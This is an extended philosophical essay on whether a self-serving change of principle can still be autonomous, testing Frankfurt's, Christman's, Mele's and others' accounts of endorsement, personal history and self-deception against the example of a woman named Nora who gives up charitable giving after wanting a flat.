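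This fits the self-serving Nora well. She is glad to have the matter settled, and she has stopped asking what she owes to strangers. But she stopped because she might have lost the flat if she had thought for another hour. Her decisiveness reflects how much she wanted to finish, and she would have been just as decisive with worse reasons.

Frankfurt conceded that his early account was obscure, and in the 1980s he explained it by comparing it with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the sum again, and then check the check. Stopping is not arbitrary if she has found no conflict between her results and expects none. Likewise, a person may stop examining her desires once she has no unresolved conflict or doubt.

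The comparison is better than Watson's objection suggests, but it does not clear Nora. Repeated checking makes a sum more reliable only if the person would notice a mistake. A shopkeeper who always forgets to carry the one will get the same wrong total every time, and she will be more confident after the fifth attempt than the first. The self-serving Nora can recheck her colleague's argument as often as she likes and find nothing wrong, because her desire still keeps her from seeing the objections.

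In the lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) quotes Frankfurt as saying that such a person can expect "accurate reviews" to confirm her view endlessly. Nora's confidence is enough to pass if she only has to expect confirmation. But if her principle has to survive reviews that really are accurate, the self-serving Nora is likely to fail, because an accurate review would have included the objections she used to find convincing. This stricter test depends on how well she reasons as well as on whether her attitudes agree.

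Holton notes that the arithmetic model does not suit every case. Sometimes a person has two conflicting desires and simply sides with one. Frankfurt says she then casts out the rejected desire as an outlaw. She may still feel it, but the conflict is now between her and the desire, instead of between two desires that are equally hers. Frankfurt calls her wholehearted when she is fully resolved in this way.

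Holton doubts that deciding can even guarantee consistency. Someone might side with her work over her family, her family over her health, and her health over her work. If she rejects the losing concern each time, the one that remains depends on which pair she considers first. Nora avoids this difficulty because she has only one conflict and settles it completely. The desire for the flat is hers, and the remaining wish to help strangers is a nuisance she has learned to ignore.

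Piper thinks that wholeheartedness has the same defect as decisiveness. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she discusses Frankfurt's suggestion that someone can commit himself wholeheartedly to a value if he fully expects never to have to revise it. She replies that if this expectation leaves no room for error, he has not properly considered the risk of being wrong, so his commitment is unjustified. By this standard, the honest Nora's commitment might be less wholehearted and more reasonable, because she thought about the question for some weeks and may still wonder now and then whether she got it right.

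In 1992, Frankfurt tried a different solution, which he called satisfaction. As Peeters quotes him, a person's psychic system is satisfied when it shows "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". She need not judge her condition good or decide to leave it as it is. This avoids the regress because satisfaction requires no further attitude with which she would also have to be satisfied.

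Peeters objects that this brings a person close to the wanton, who does not care which desire moves him. Someone might also have no inclination to change because she is depressed or resigned. Frankfurt would answer that the absence of any wish to change must come with reflection, and he says it must be neither wantonly unselfconscious nor deliberately contrived. But the self-serving Nora is not a wanton. She has reflected a good deal, she is cheerful, she did not set out to deceive herself, and she has no wish to change anything.

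*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) has a version of the idea that might exclude some rationalizers. It describes satisfaction as having no still higher-order aversion to the desire, at any level. If Kant was right that conscience keeps troubling people, or D'Cruz that they half know their reasons are bad, many rationalizers have such an aversion and so are not satisfied. But a rationalizer who rationalizes well enough to lose her last misgivings would count as satisfied.

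Frankfurt later looked for something firmer than the absence of doubt. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, explains that on this later view a person is autonomous only when she acts from the essential character of her will. This consists of what she cannot help willing, provided that she also cannot help endorsing this inability. Someone might say, for example, that abandoning her child is unthinkable, and that she would not wish to become able to think of it. Frankfurt believed that people who act against such concerns betray themselves. When Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter for the sake of his army, Frankfurt says that in a sense the man he had been no longer exists. (Velleman points out that he lives long enough for his wife to murder him.)

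This condition does not separate the two Noras either. If giving to strangers was essential to Nora's will, she betrayed herself by giving it up, even if a good argument persuaded her. If it was not essential, she could drop it for any reason without betraying herself. The condition also seems to discourage honest changes of mind. Velleman mentions Christian fundamentalist students who felt that a class discussion of same-sex marriage threatened their identities. Frankfurt's view seems to imply that they could refuse to reconsider in order to preserve themselves. Velleman thinks changing their minds would threaten only their picture of themselves, which they could revise in time.

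### Whether values or policies do better

Watson replaced a person's higher-order desires with her values, which he defined as the principles and ends she would say, in a cool moment and without self-deception, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Judgments about what is worth doing are not desires about other desires, so they do not lead to ever higher orders of desire.

This is an improvement in one way, because we can ask someone for her reasons for a judgment. But Nora's judgment has changed too. She now thinks that a comfortable home for her family is worth more than helping strangers, and she acts accordingly. If Watson's theory excludes her, it is because of the words "without self-deception". He is right to want that condition, but we would need more than a comparison of her values with her actions to tell whether she has deceived herself.

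Even that might not be enough, because on Piper's account of self-deception a self-serving revision need not involve any.

Piper argues that Watson only moves the regress from desires to values. She imagines someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon every evening. He could call this part of a good, fulfilling and defensible life, but Piper says of such ends that "merely calling them defensible does not make them defensible". We would want to know why it was defensible, and to whom. Most of us don't ask this about wanting friends, and Piper suggests that this is because that desire, unlike the desire to howl at the moon, is already intelligible to us.

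She also doubts Watson's assumption that people always identify with their values instead of their appetites. When people act on a desire, they form an intention and carry it out, so the desire expresses who they are at that moment, regardless of their reasoned judgment about it. If the conflict lasts, we may have to conclude that the person is divided, rather than that only her values belong to her real self. This seems right about a weak-willed Nora, but it matters less for the self-serving Nora, whose values and desires now agree.

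Piper concludes that the grounds for ending the series cannot be desires, because we could always ask why those desires should count. She looks instead to norms, above all a norm of theoretical rationality that keeps the self unified. But her later account of rationalization implies that a person may feel unified only because they have ignored or relabelled whatever did not fit. Consistency can therefore justify a commitment only if the person has achieved it by acknowledging the facts.

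Bratman's policies have the further advantage of excluding desires that a person merely goes along with. Killmister reports in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that Bratman and Velleman both criticized Frankfurt because depression or boredom could make a person go along with a desire. Bratman therefore requires a policy of treating the desire, or its object, as something that justifies acting. A desire that moves someone only because she wants to be rid of it does not qualify. If Nora had signed the lease only to stop lying awake thinking about the flat, she would not have met Bratman's condition.

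But the self-serving Nora thinks a better home is worth having, and she has adopted a policy of putting her family's comfort first. A policy commits her to more than a passing judgment would, because it has to guide her on many occasions and fit with her other plans. Someone who adopted a new policy for every purchase would not really have one. But Nora needs to change hers only once, and she could then keep the new policy for thirty years and organize her life around it.

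If we give her old policy more authority because it had guided her for years, we must also say that the honest Nora acted against her own policy when she accepted her colleague's argument. A rule that favors old commitments will protect them from good reasons as well as bad ones, unless it includes a way to distinguish them.

In *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, Taylor argues that Frankfurt's account of satisfaction fails because it rests on the person's own attitudes to her desires. All the proposals so far have a similar problem, except where they include accuracy or freedom from self-deception. They depend on how Nora's present attitudes fit together, and a thorough rationalizer can make her attitudes fit in every way they require. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts such structural theories, which it attributes to Frankfurt and Bratman, with procedural ones such as Christman's, which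 respond to the regress differently.

### Velleman on the wish to be wholehearted

The objections so far are consistent with wholeheartedness being good, even if it does not prove autonomy. Velleman doubts that it is good. In his 2001 essay *Identification and Identity*, he suggests that the ideal of wholeheartedness attracts us because we are afraid of our own mixed feelings.

Frankfurt compares a person who makes up her mind to a body that heals itself. Velleman tests the comparison on Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The patient would repeatedly do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it. He seems to be a clear example of someone whose ambivalence made him ill.

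But Freud blamed the man's neurosis on how he dealt with his hatred. He often thought of harm coming to his father, but insisted that these were only trains of thought, not wishes. His hostility shifted to other people, including Freud, and to himself. He once said he wanted to describe a criminal act that he clearly remembered committing, although he did not recognize himself as its author. By disowning his hatred, he kept it separate from his love, so neither feeling could moderate the other. Velleman concludes that the man suffered from "something like Frankfurt's cure".

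In Velleman's view, he should have accepted that he was ambivalent and that the hostility was part of him. This makes sense even if Freud's theories of childhood are wrong. Most people who love their parents are also angry with them at times, and the anger is usually easier to manage if they let it mix with their affection. People who treat their anger as if it weren't part of them may find that it keeps coming back at full strength.

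Velleman then explains why we might prefer to disown such feelings. A son may fear that his anger will destroy his love, and he would find it comforting to think that the love belongs to his nature while the anger comes from outside. Velleman compares him to Jean-Paul Sartre's waiter, who plays at being a waiter and nothing more, because the son likewise imagines that he consists only of his love. Velleman calls this self-deception, and he suspects that Frankfurt's talk of identifying with some desires and casting out others appeals to readers because they know the fantasy well.

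Velleman is in effect accusing philosophers of rationalizing a theory of the self. He grants that a theory isn't false just because people would like it to be true, and complains only that in this case the wish seems to have come before the evidence. That is hard to prove, and he does not show that Frankfurt's readers were persuaded in this way. Some of them may simply have noticed that indecision was making them miserable. The Rat Man case is better evidence, though it is a single, severe case.

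Frankfurt's best reply, as Peeters reports it, is that repressing a desire means hiding it in the unconscious, whereas identifying with one desire over another does not require this and may even rule it out. This is a good answer, because a man who says "I hate my father, and I won't let that decide how I treat him" has rejected his hatred without concealing it. The Rat Man could not have said this, since he denied that his thoughts were hostile. Many people regularly reject spiteful impulses without apparent harm.

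Velleman had already acknowledged that Frankfurt does not recommend repression, but he suspected that conscious rejection would hardly have been healthier for the Rat Man. Frankfurt makes caring the foundation of practical reason, so a person has no more basic grounds for rejecting a desire than what she cares about. In that case, Jech (2009) argues in *Wholehearted Love*, dissociating herself from a desire is little more than self-deception. This may go too far, since somebody who rejects her spite because she cares about a friend need not be deceived about anything. But Jech's point does apply to a person who must choose between two things she cares about.

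Even if we fully accept Frankfurt's reply, it does not help us with the self-serving Nora, because she can openly reject her remaining concern for strangers. She says the pang she feels when a charity writes to her is guilt left over from a time when she held herself to an impossible standard. She has hidden no feeling from herself, but she has overlooked that she came to think the standard impossible when she saw the flat. She can therefore know all her desires without knowing that her desire for the flat changed her mind.

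Velleman's advice might have helped her earlier. If she had admitted that she badly wanted the flat and still cared about people in need, she would have been uncomfortable, but she could have asked whether her desire for the flat was affecting her opinion of that concern. She hurried to resolve the conflict, and so lost the opposing view that might have made her suspicious. Ambivalence would not have guaranteed an honest answer, and she eventually had to decide about the lease.

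### Two kinds of endorsement

People may mean different things when they say they endorse a desire. According to Holton's lecture notes, Frankfurt later described identification as acceptance, which does not require approval. This makes it even easier for a person to bring her attitudes into line with a desire, since she does not have to approve of it.

Killmister uses characters like Isaac, whom Woody Allen plays in *Manhattan*, to distinguish two kinds of endorsement. Isaac is attracted to Tracy, who is seventeen and still at school. On Killmister's reading, he knows that his desire is unreasonable, but he treats this as a further reason to pursue her because he thinks of himself as a neurotic person who has unreasonable desires. He endorses the desire as a reason for action but not as reasonable.

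Killmister assesses different dimensions of autonomy separately. One, self-definition, depends on whether a person regards her desires and feelings as reasonable. Another, internal self-realization, depends on whether she forms her intentions in line with what she thinks she has most reason to do. A third depends on whether she then carries out those intentions. Isaac does badly on the first and may do well on the second. We would miss this difference if we considered only whether he endorses his desire.

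The distinction allows for a third Nora, who thinks her wish for a larger flat is greedy but takes the flat anyway. She says she has always been greedy about homes and that it would be dishonest to live as though she were not. She has found a reason to act on her desire without changing her opinion of it. We may not admire her, but she has a more accurate view of the desire than the self-serving Nora does.

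On Killmister's account, however, the self-serving Nora is the more autonomous of the two. She thinks that the desire is reasonable and that it gives her a reason to move, so she scores well on both dimensions. Her autonomy would even have increased during the month she spent rationalizing. If she had signed the lease at the start, when she still condemned the desire, she would have acted against her own standards in both respects. By the end she had changed those standards and no longer condemned the desire.

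This happens because Killmister deliberately lets each person decide which standard applies to a desire, such as whether it is rational or morally appropriate, and whether the desire meets it. The aim is to avoid making autonomy require correct opinions, which is sensible because people can govern themselves and still be wrong. But if nothing limits how a person arrives at her standards, she can count as more autonomous by lowering them.

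People may be especially likely to revise their commitments to fit their desires because desires and feelings are often hard to change. Killmister disagrees with philosophers who hold that a feeling usually fades once we judge it unreasonable, and mentions a science exhibit that invites visitors to drink from a fountain inside a clean, unused toilet bowl. The visitors agree that the water is not disgusting but still feel disgusted. If Nora's longing for the flat is equally hard to change, she cannot get rid of it by disapproving of it. She can either live with the conflict or relieve it by reconsidering her disapproval.

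### What endorsement is worth as evidence

Even if endorsement does not make a choice a person's own, we might learn something about the choice from it. People sometimes approve of a principle because they have noticed that it is a good one. But we can learn less from their approval if they would be likely to approve of a bad principle too.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people like Nora consider a sound principle and another 100 consider an unsound one, so the initial chance that any one of them has a sound principle is 50 per cent. If nobody has anything to gain, suppose 90 people endorse the sound principle and 10 endorse the unsound one. Then 90 of the 100 people who endorse their principle have a sound one, so learning that someone endorses hers raises the probability that it is sound from 50 to 90 per cent.

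Now suppose that either principle would let them have a flat they want. The sound principle still persuades 90 people, but the unsound one now persuades 80, because people no longer look hard for its faults. Of the 170 people who endorse a principle, 90, or about 53 per cent, endorse a sound one. Their endorsement is now almost no evidence that the principle is sound, although each of them may be as confident as before.

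If accepting the principle instead meant losing the flat, perhaps only 60 people would accept the sound one and only 2 the unsound one. About 97 per cent of those who accepted a principle would then have a sound one. This is why we tend to be impressed when someone accepts a principle that goes against her interests, though she might also accept it because she wants others to admire her.

A result of 53 per cent means that we can't rely on Nora's opinion of her new principle, but it does not make the principle itself doubtful. We can still examine her colleague's argument, and if the argument is good, Nora's reasons for liking it do not make it worse.

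The figure also can't show whether the principle is really her own, since someone can revise a principle honestly and still be wrong, or revise it self-servingly and be right by luck. If duties to help do arise from shared life, the self-serving Nora's principle would be correct, but that would not show that she had governed herself in adopting it.

We can do a similar calculation for whether Nora revised her principle honestly. Take 100 people who revised a principle honestly and 100 who did so to get what they wanted, and suppose that 95 in each group approve of the result. Half of the 190 who approve revised honestly, so approval leaves the probability at 50 per cent. Approval would be much stronger evidence against weakness of will, because weak-willed people usually disapprove of what they have done. To judge whether Nora revised honestly, we would need evidence that differs between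 the two groups, such as what she thought of her colleague's argument before she saw the flat.

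## Conditions on how a commitment was formed

Both Noras approve of the same principle, and the obvious difference between them is how they came to hold it. Some philosophers include this history in the definition of autonomy, so that a desire or commitment is a person's own only if she acquired it in the right way. The usual reason, given in Hyun's (1999) *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, is that a person's higher-order desires may themselves come from indoctrination, so they can't guarantee that a choice is hers. Hyun therefore requires a person's values to have a history free of coercion and manipulation.

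But only Nora's own wish for a flat interfered with her thinking, and nobody coerced or manipulated her. A theory of this kind has to explain why an influence from inside a person can undermine her autonomy the way a brainwasher would.

### Christman's conditions

The American philosopher John Christman has worked on this question since the late 1980s. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) grants that nobody creates her own will from nothing, and asks which influences are compatible with self-government. In one of his examples, which Jennings (1996) discusses at length in *The concept of autonomy*, a woman comes back from a religious cult repeating its creed, and her friends hardly recognize her. She may identify completely with her new desires. Her beliefs may be strange, but so are those of many believers whom we consider autonomous. Christman thinks the way she acquired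 them is what bothers us.

He holds that a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she meets three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes before criticizing them. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not arise, or would not have arisen, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
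3. Her reflection on how the desire developed is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman uses "desire" broadly enough to include values, so we can apply the conditions to Nora's principle. He leaves open whether they also apply to beliefs, which matters a little here because her principle is partly a belief about what people owe one another.

*Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (Christman, 1991) explains the terms more fully. The condition about resistance concerns the process and not its result, such as how I feel about the way I came to be in love rather than whom I love. Factors that inhibit reflection include drugs and emotional stress. A person may expose herself to them if she chooses to with a clear head, as when someone undergoes hypnosis to quit smoking. To be minimally rational, she must only avoid acting on manifest inconsistencies, which are contradictions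 among her beliefs and desires that she could easily bring to mind. Her beliefs need not fit the evidence, and her values need not be correct. Christman, as quoted by Jennings, does not want self-government to amount to "being, simply, smart".

The honest Nora meets all these conditions. She watched her opinion change over several weeks, did not want to stop it, thought clearly, and ended up with a consistent view.

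The self-serving Nora meets these conditions nearly as well. She was sober and calm, attended to her colleague's argument, and was glad to find it convincing. Her wish for the flat kept certain objections from coming to mind, but it did not impair her ability to reflect. She could have planned a holiday or judged a friend's quarrel as well as ever. She does not contradict herself either, because she no longer holds her earlier view that the argument was weak.

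We might say that she attended only to the argument and never to the influence of the flat, so we should ask whether she would have resisted if she had noticed it. That depends on when she noticed. In the first week she still disapproved of her desire and would probably have been alarmed to find it affecting her judgment. By the fourth week she would have had an explanation ready. The ban on self-deception is the only condition she clearly fails throughout.

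Christman later revised his conditions. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he admits that a person may judge a trait very differently from how she judges the way she acquired it. She might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught her. On the 1991 conditions, resenting the lessons would seem to make her love of playing less her own. Christman therefore came to ask whether a person would reject the trait itself once she understood where it came from.

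The version in his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009), which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out in full, applies to a person's basic values and commitments. It has five conditions:

1. She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the commitment.
2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. We are to imagine her reflecting on it at length, under a variety of conditions, and in light of an adequate description of how it arose.
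4. After this reflection she would not be alienated from it. That is, she would not feel and judge that it could have no place in an acceptable story of her life, given who she has been over time.
5. No reflection-distorting factors constrain the reflection we are imagining.

Non-alienation is a milder requirement than wholehearted approval. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman describes an alienated person as someone who wants to reject a trait and feels constricted by it, as though by an external force. One of his examples is a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt.

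This version is more useful. An adequate description of Nora's month would have to mention the flat, and the varied conditions would presumably include some in which she could no longer have it, or in which her brother was ill. The honest Nora could read the description without discomfort, but the self-serving Nora has long thought of herself as someone who lives by her principles, and she might struggle to reconcile that with a month in which she stopped helping people because she wanted a second bedroom.

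Or she might laugh and say that the flat was a lucky accident, because it made her face a question she had been too timid to ask. Then she is not alienated, and she counts as autonomous unless something has distorted her reflection. In the same essay, Christman describes distorting factors as those that guarantee a particular result. Nora's wish for the flat fits this description fairly well, since she would have kept looking for a flaw in the argument if its conclusion had gone against her interests. But then the ban on distortion decides her case, as the ban on self-deception did before. Quante makes the same complaint in general terms. When a person should feel alienated but doesn't, the ban on distorting factors settles whether she is autonomous, and the requirement of non-alienation adds nothing.

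### Whether self-deception explains the difference

If we say that the second Nora's principle is not her own because she deceived herself, we may only be repeating that she adopted it because it suited her. To explain why it is not her own, we need to know how self-deception affects a person's control over her commitments. Christman's work suggests two answers.

In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman calls the ban on self-deception an elaboration of his rationality condition, which excludes manifest inconsistencies because they threaten the unity of the self. That makes sense if a self-deceiver still believes the truth, a familiar view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* traces to a comparison with deceiving another person. If Nora both believed and disbelieved that she owed strangers a tenth of her income, she would be divided in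 the way that worries Christman.

If Mele is right about self-deception, however, a self-deceived person need not hold contradictory beliefs. Even if she did, she would have hidden one of them well from herself, and Christman excludes only inconsistencies that a person could easily bring to mind. So the ban on self-deception needs a justification other than a requirement of consistency.

The more promising answer starts from what Christman calls the motivating idea of his theory, that an autonomous person is in a position to know how and why her character is changing. He compares this awareness to what the philosopher Herbert Fingarette called "spelling out" a belief to oneself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Fingarette's theory, a self-deceiver avoids spelling out something that threatens her self-conception, and also avoids spelling out that she is doing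 so. Nora can fully explain her colleague's argument, but she cannot explain how the flat affected her opinion of it. She could not see this influence, so she had no chance to accept or resist it.

This explanation has two advantages. It applies even if Nora's new principle is sound, because she is still wrong about why she holds it. It also covers people who have no flattering self-image to protect, since they too may fail to see what changed their minds.

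But the explanation is too broad. The honest Nora does not know everything that influenced her either. Perhaps she listened patiently because she had slept well, or because her colleague has a pleasant voice. If any unnoticed influence stopped a commitment from being a person's own, nobody would have commitments of their own. We need to know which unnoticed influences matter.

### Reviewing a history by the standards it produced

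The 2009 conditions have a further difficulty, because they rely on a person's review of her own history. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, points out that her response would depend on what she is like now. A skilled brainwasher could put new values at the centre of his victim's outlook, so that she would usually judge the rest of herself by them and seldom question them. If she learned what he had done, she might well thank him. Jennings similarly imagines that a convert might think it virtuous to acquire desires by falling under a wise leader's influence.

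Christman was aware of the problem in 1991. In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*, he criticizes a similar theory by Robert Young because conditioning might be so strong that someone would still identify with her desires after learning their source. He thought his own conditions on reflection would exclude such cases, but whether they do depends on what counts as inhibited or self-deceived reflection.

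Nora would face the same circle. If we showed her an accurate record of the month in which she changed her mind, including every objection she had failed to recall, she could reply that, by her new principle, those objections supported a duty that nobody has. Forgetting them therefore did her no harm, and remembering them might have kept her in error. She could regard the flat as a lucky influence that helped her reach the right view.

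However, Nora's circle has a gap. The convert's new creed includes views about how people should form their beliefs, whereas her new principle concerns only whom she ought to help. It doesn't permit her to believe whatever suits her. If her landlord talked himself out of returning a deposit in the same way, she would see through it at once. She hasn't revised that standard, so she could still use it to object to how she came to her new principle. The circle closes only if she also revises her standards of reasoning, for example by deciding that guilt is always a symptom of something or that only pedants care about objections. She has already started to do this, since her old objections now strike her as pedantic.

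We could avoid the circle by consulting the earlier Nora. We could ask whether she would mind coming to believe the new principle because someone had answered her objections, and whether she would mind if it were because a nice flat had made her forget them. She would surely mind only the second. We need not ask what she thinks of the principle itself, because Christman's 1991 condition concerns the process and not its result. This separates the two versions of her story without assuming that her old principle was right.

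But a person's earlier standards may be the worse ones. Imagine a man who grew up in a sect that considers all doubt sinful. At twenty he would have condemned any process that might lead him to leave, including careful reading. If we judged his later decisions by the standards he held then, we could never say he left of his own accord.

Quante describes the general problem as a choice between two kinds of standard for the imagined reflection. If it uses the person's own standards, she may feel no alienation where she ought to. If it relies on general assumptions about what is reasonable, we no longer learn much about her in particular. He proposes that we stop looking for a complete list of conditions, presume that adults are autonomous, and consider specific reasons for doubt as they arise. *Disputing Autonomy* raises the related objection that theories like Christman's treat autonomy as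 a metaphysical matter and so cannot account well for how people claim it and challenge one another's claims to it.

We should probably treat one another this way in practice. Nora's friends should assume that she knows her own mind unless they learn something that seems to count against it, such as what she used to say about her colleague's argument. But if they learn this, they still need to know what would make it a good reason to doubt her autonomy, and they can't work that out from the presumption.

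### Mele on acquiring a desire and keeping it

Mele accepts that history matters but thinks that Christman's first theory left out people's present relation to their desires. Weimer retells Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who goes further than Frankfurt's physician. After careful thought, she makes herself a heroin addict to experience the effects directly. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous and thinks she should get rid of her craving at once, but she can't, even though she developed it autonomously. Mele concludes that developing a desire autonomously, possessing it autonomously, and being autonomous in how it affects one's actions are different things.

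In 1993 Mele therefore suggested a further requirement, that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that shedding it would be best. According to Mele, Christman said in correspondence that he wanted the rationality condition to apply to the present as well. But neither Nora thinks she should drop her principle, so both satisfy Mele's requirement.

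Another of Mele's criticisms is more useful here. Christman had argued that irresistible desires are not always unfree. A sprinter who has built up her concentration cannot help lunging forward at the gun, and we would call this unfree only if her desire to run overcame a desire to stop. Mele imagines that spectators have often shouted at this sprinter as a prank, and that she has formed a policy of ignoring them. A shout gives her a weak, passing desire not to run, but she runs anyway. Mele sees no reason why merely having that desire should make her start less autonomous.

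On Mele's view, conflict between desires is not enough to make people unfree. If it were, the self-serving Nora would have freed herself by giving up the principle that opposed her wish. On his view, she could have kept the principle, gone on wanting the flat, and still governed herself well while feeling a little sorry about it.

Mele's fuller theory, in his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), deals with pairs of people whom Weimer calls psychological twins. They have exactly the same beliefs, values and abilities, but one developed them in the ordinary way and the other got them from a team of brainwashers. Mele thinks only the first is autonomous. As Weimer explains it, a person is compelled to have an attitude, in Mele's sense, if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and if she is now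 practically unable to shed it as a result. The bypassing does not count if she arranged it herself. An attitude that a person is compelled to have is not autonomously hers.

It is hard to say that Nora's wish for the flat bypassed her capacities, because she spent all month using them to compare arguments, consider what families owe one another, and reach a judgment. Her capacities worked badly, but they still contributed to the result. She could also probably still give up her principle if an honest friend pressed her. So she does not meet Mele's conditions for compulsion, and rationalizers seldom will, because rationalization is a way of using one's reason. This does not commit Mele to calling her autonomous, since, as Weimer notes, Mele's account of compulsion describes only one way an attitude can fail to be a person's own. But her case is far from the brainwashing examples that led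 philosophers to care about an attitude's history.

Weimer proposes a different addition, partly adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. To keep an attitude autonomously, a person must be disposed and able to recognize when she should review it in light of new information, to review it rationally, and to act on the result. Weimer's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could do no other. Luther's inability to abandon his views does not seem to make him less autonomous. But suppose that the night before his declaration, someone had shown him reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages on which he relied. If his commitment had left him unable even to take in that evidence, we would begin to wonder whether he held it autonomously.

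If Nora's colleague tells her he has found a mistake in his argument, the honest Nora will want to know what it is, but the self-serving Nora may well change the subject. Weimer's condition can therefore distinguish the two where Mele's cannot, but only on the basis of what each would do now.

### How much self-knowledge to require

Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that if autonomy demands accurate reflection on our motives, most of us systematically lack it. He cites research on cognitive dissonance, on people's tendency to credit themselves with their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, and on their mistakes about the causes of their own behaviour. Requiring people to know what caused their commitments might therefore leave few of us with much autonomy. Some of the dissonance research has since held up poorly, but the general point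 depends only on the modest claim that people are often wrong about why they do things.

He adds that reflection can itself cause the error. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to Arabella. When he reflects on the cold sweats he suffers at the thought of losing Sue, he takes them for a friend's concern for a relative. At first, Jude misreads his desire so that he can keep his commitment, unlike Nora, who gives hers up to satisfy a desire. Neither could have accurately described what was going on.

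Christman replies that his test is "purely subjective". It depends on how a person would feel from her own point of view, and does not require her to be right about her motives. His concern here is political legitimacy, which in the liberal tradition depends on citizens endorsing the principles by which the state governs them. For that purpose, he argues, we let people speak for themselves because their commitments have to be ones they embrace, not because they are experts on their own minds. They can be mistaken about what moves them as long as they take responsibility for the positions they adopt.

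This is a good reason to let Nora vote as she likes on foreign aid and spend her money as she chooses. Her fellow citizens should not have to investigate her motives first, and it would be dangerous to let them. But this reason does not show whether she governed herself when she changed her mind. Under a theory that relies on her review of her own mistaken version of events, she will always count as having governed herself, because in that version she simply heard a good argument.

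The 2009 conditions seem to avoid this difficulty by requiring an adequate description of the person's history. Since the reflection is only imaginary, Nora does not have to know the truth about herself. We ask how she would react if she did, which means we have to predict her response to facts she has never faced. Christman conceded in *Defending Historical Autonomy* that such hypothetical tests are problematic, because irrelevant accidents could affect the outcome. For example, Nora might disown her principle if a friend told her the truth kindly, but cling to it if her sister told her with a sneer. It would be odd if her autonomy depended on which of them we imagined.

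### Adaptive preferences and deliberate changes of character

The related debate about adaptive preferences gives a better idea of which hidden influences matter. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster illustrates these preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with Aesop's fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In his account, adaptive preferences form through a process that the person neither chooses nor notices.

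Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her desires to fit her circumstances. Someone who has lost the use of her legs may set out to care less about mountains and more about music, knowing why she is doing so. Elster suggested that people who plan their character tend to think more of what they can have, whereas people whose preferences adapt tend to think less of what they can't.

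Christman uses a similar contrast to answer Isaiah Berlin, who raised much the same problem as Zimmerman's contented prisoner. Berlin compared becoming free by giving up one's desires to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. Christman replies that a slave who stops wanting what his chains prevent is no freer if the chains forced the change. But he imagines a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave it. If someone then chains the door, the monk loses nothing, because the chains played no part in forming his wishes.

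Elster thought that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, but he did not fully explain why. He compared autonomy in forming desires to good judgment in forming beliefs, without settling what makes a way of forming desires good. Colburn explains the lack of autonomy with the idea of covert influence. An influence is covert, in his sense, if it can explain a person's preference only while she is unaware that it does. The fox, for example, could not go on disliking the grapes if he saw that he disliked them only because they were too high. For Colburn, autonomy involves deciding for oneself what is valuable, and a covert influence undermines this because the person has not decided on the preference it produces. Character planning does not have this defect, since the woman who takes up music can know why she did it.

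This answers the question that Christman's ideal of self-awareness left open. The honest Nora may not have noticed that she listened to her colleague because she liked his voice, but if she had, she could still have found his argument convincing. The self-serving Nora's wish for the flat could change her mind only while she was unaware of its influence. If she had realised that she found the argument convincing because she wanted the flat, she would have had to look for a better reason or admit that she had none.

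Even so, Nora differs from the fox because she had a choice. Elster proposed that if a person is free either to do something or not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her wish to do it. This seems a sensible test for ruling out adaptive preferences, and Nora easily passes it. So a person can have every option she could want and still be subject to a covert influence.

A person who changes her principles to fit her wants is also in a different position from one who changes her wants to fit her options. A woman who has come to want only what her husband allows may still believe that people should live as they choose, and she may one day apply this belief to her own marriage. Her first-order preferences have adapted, but she has kept a standard by which she could criticize them. Nora has changed her standard, so while she holds her new principle, she has less basis for criticizing her desire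 than she had before she saw the flat.

Nora could also have done something like character planning. If giving away a tenth had made her tired and resentful, she could have decided to give a twentieth instead, and told her friends that she still thought people should give more but could not keep it up herself. She would have known why her policy had changed, and would not have needed to deceive anyone. However, this works only for policies and habits, because she cannot simply decide what to believe. If she insists on having both the flat and a clear conscience, and has no good argument, only a covert influence can give her the belief she needs.

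### Whether history is only evidence

A critic could accept all this and still deny that the past matters in itself. A buyer asks whether a house has ever flooded because the walls may still be damp. If they are dry and sound, the buyer has no further reason to care about the flood. Similarly, we may care how Nora changed her mind only because it is evidence of what she is like now, such as whether she would listen to an objection.

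According to Weimer, philosophers who look only at a person's present state can either deny that psychological twins differ in autonomy, as Frankfurt seems to do, or look for some ability that the brainwashed twin must lack. David Shoemaker takes the second approach and suggests that she cannot critically reflect on her implanted motives and alter them. Weimer replies that brainwashers need not remove this ability, since they can get the same result by making the new values so central that she rarely thinks of questioning them.

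The critic's view is more plausible for Nora than for the twins, because the two versions of her differ in the present. The self-serving Nora, unlike the honest one, would probably still turn against her colleague's argument if it began to cost her money.

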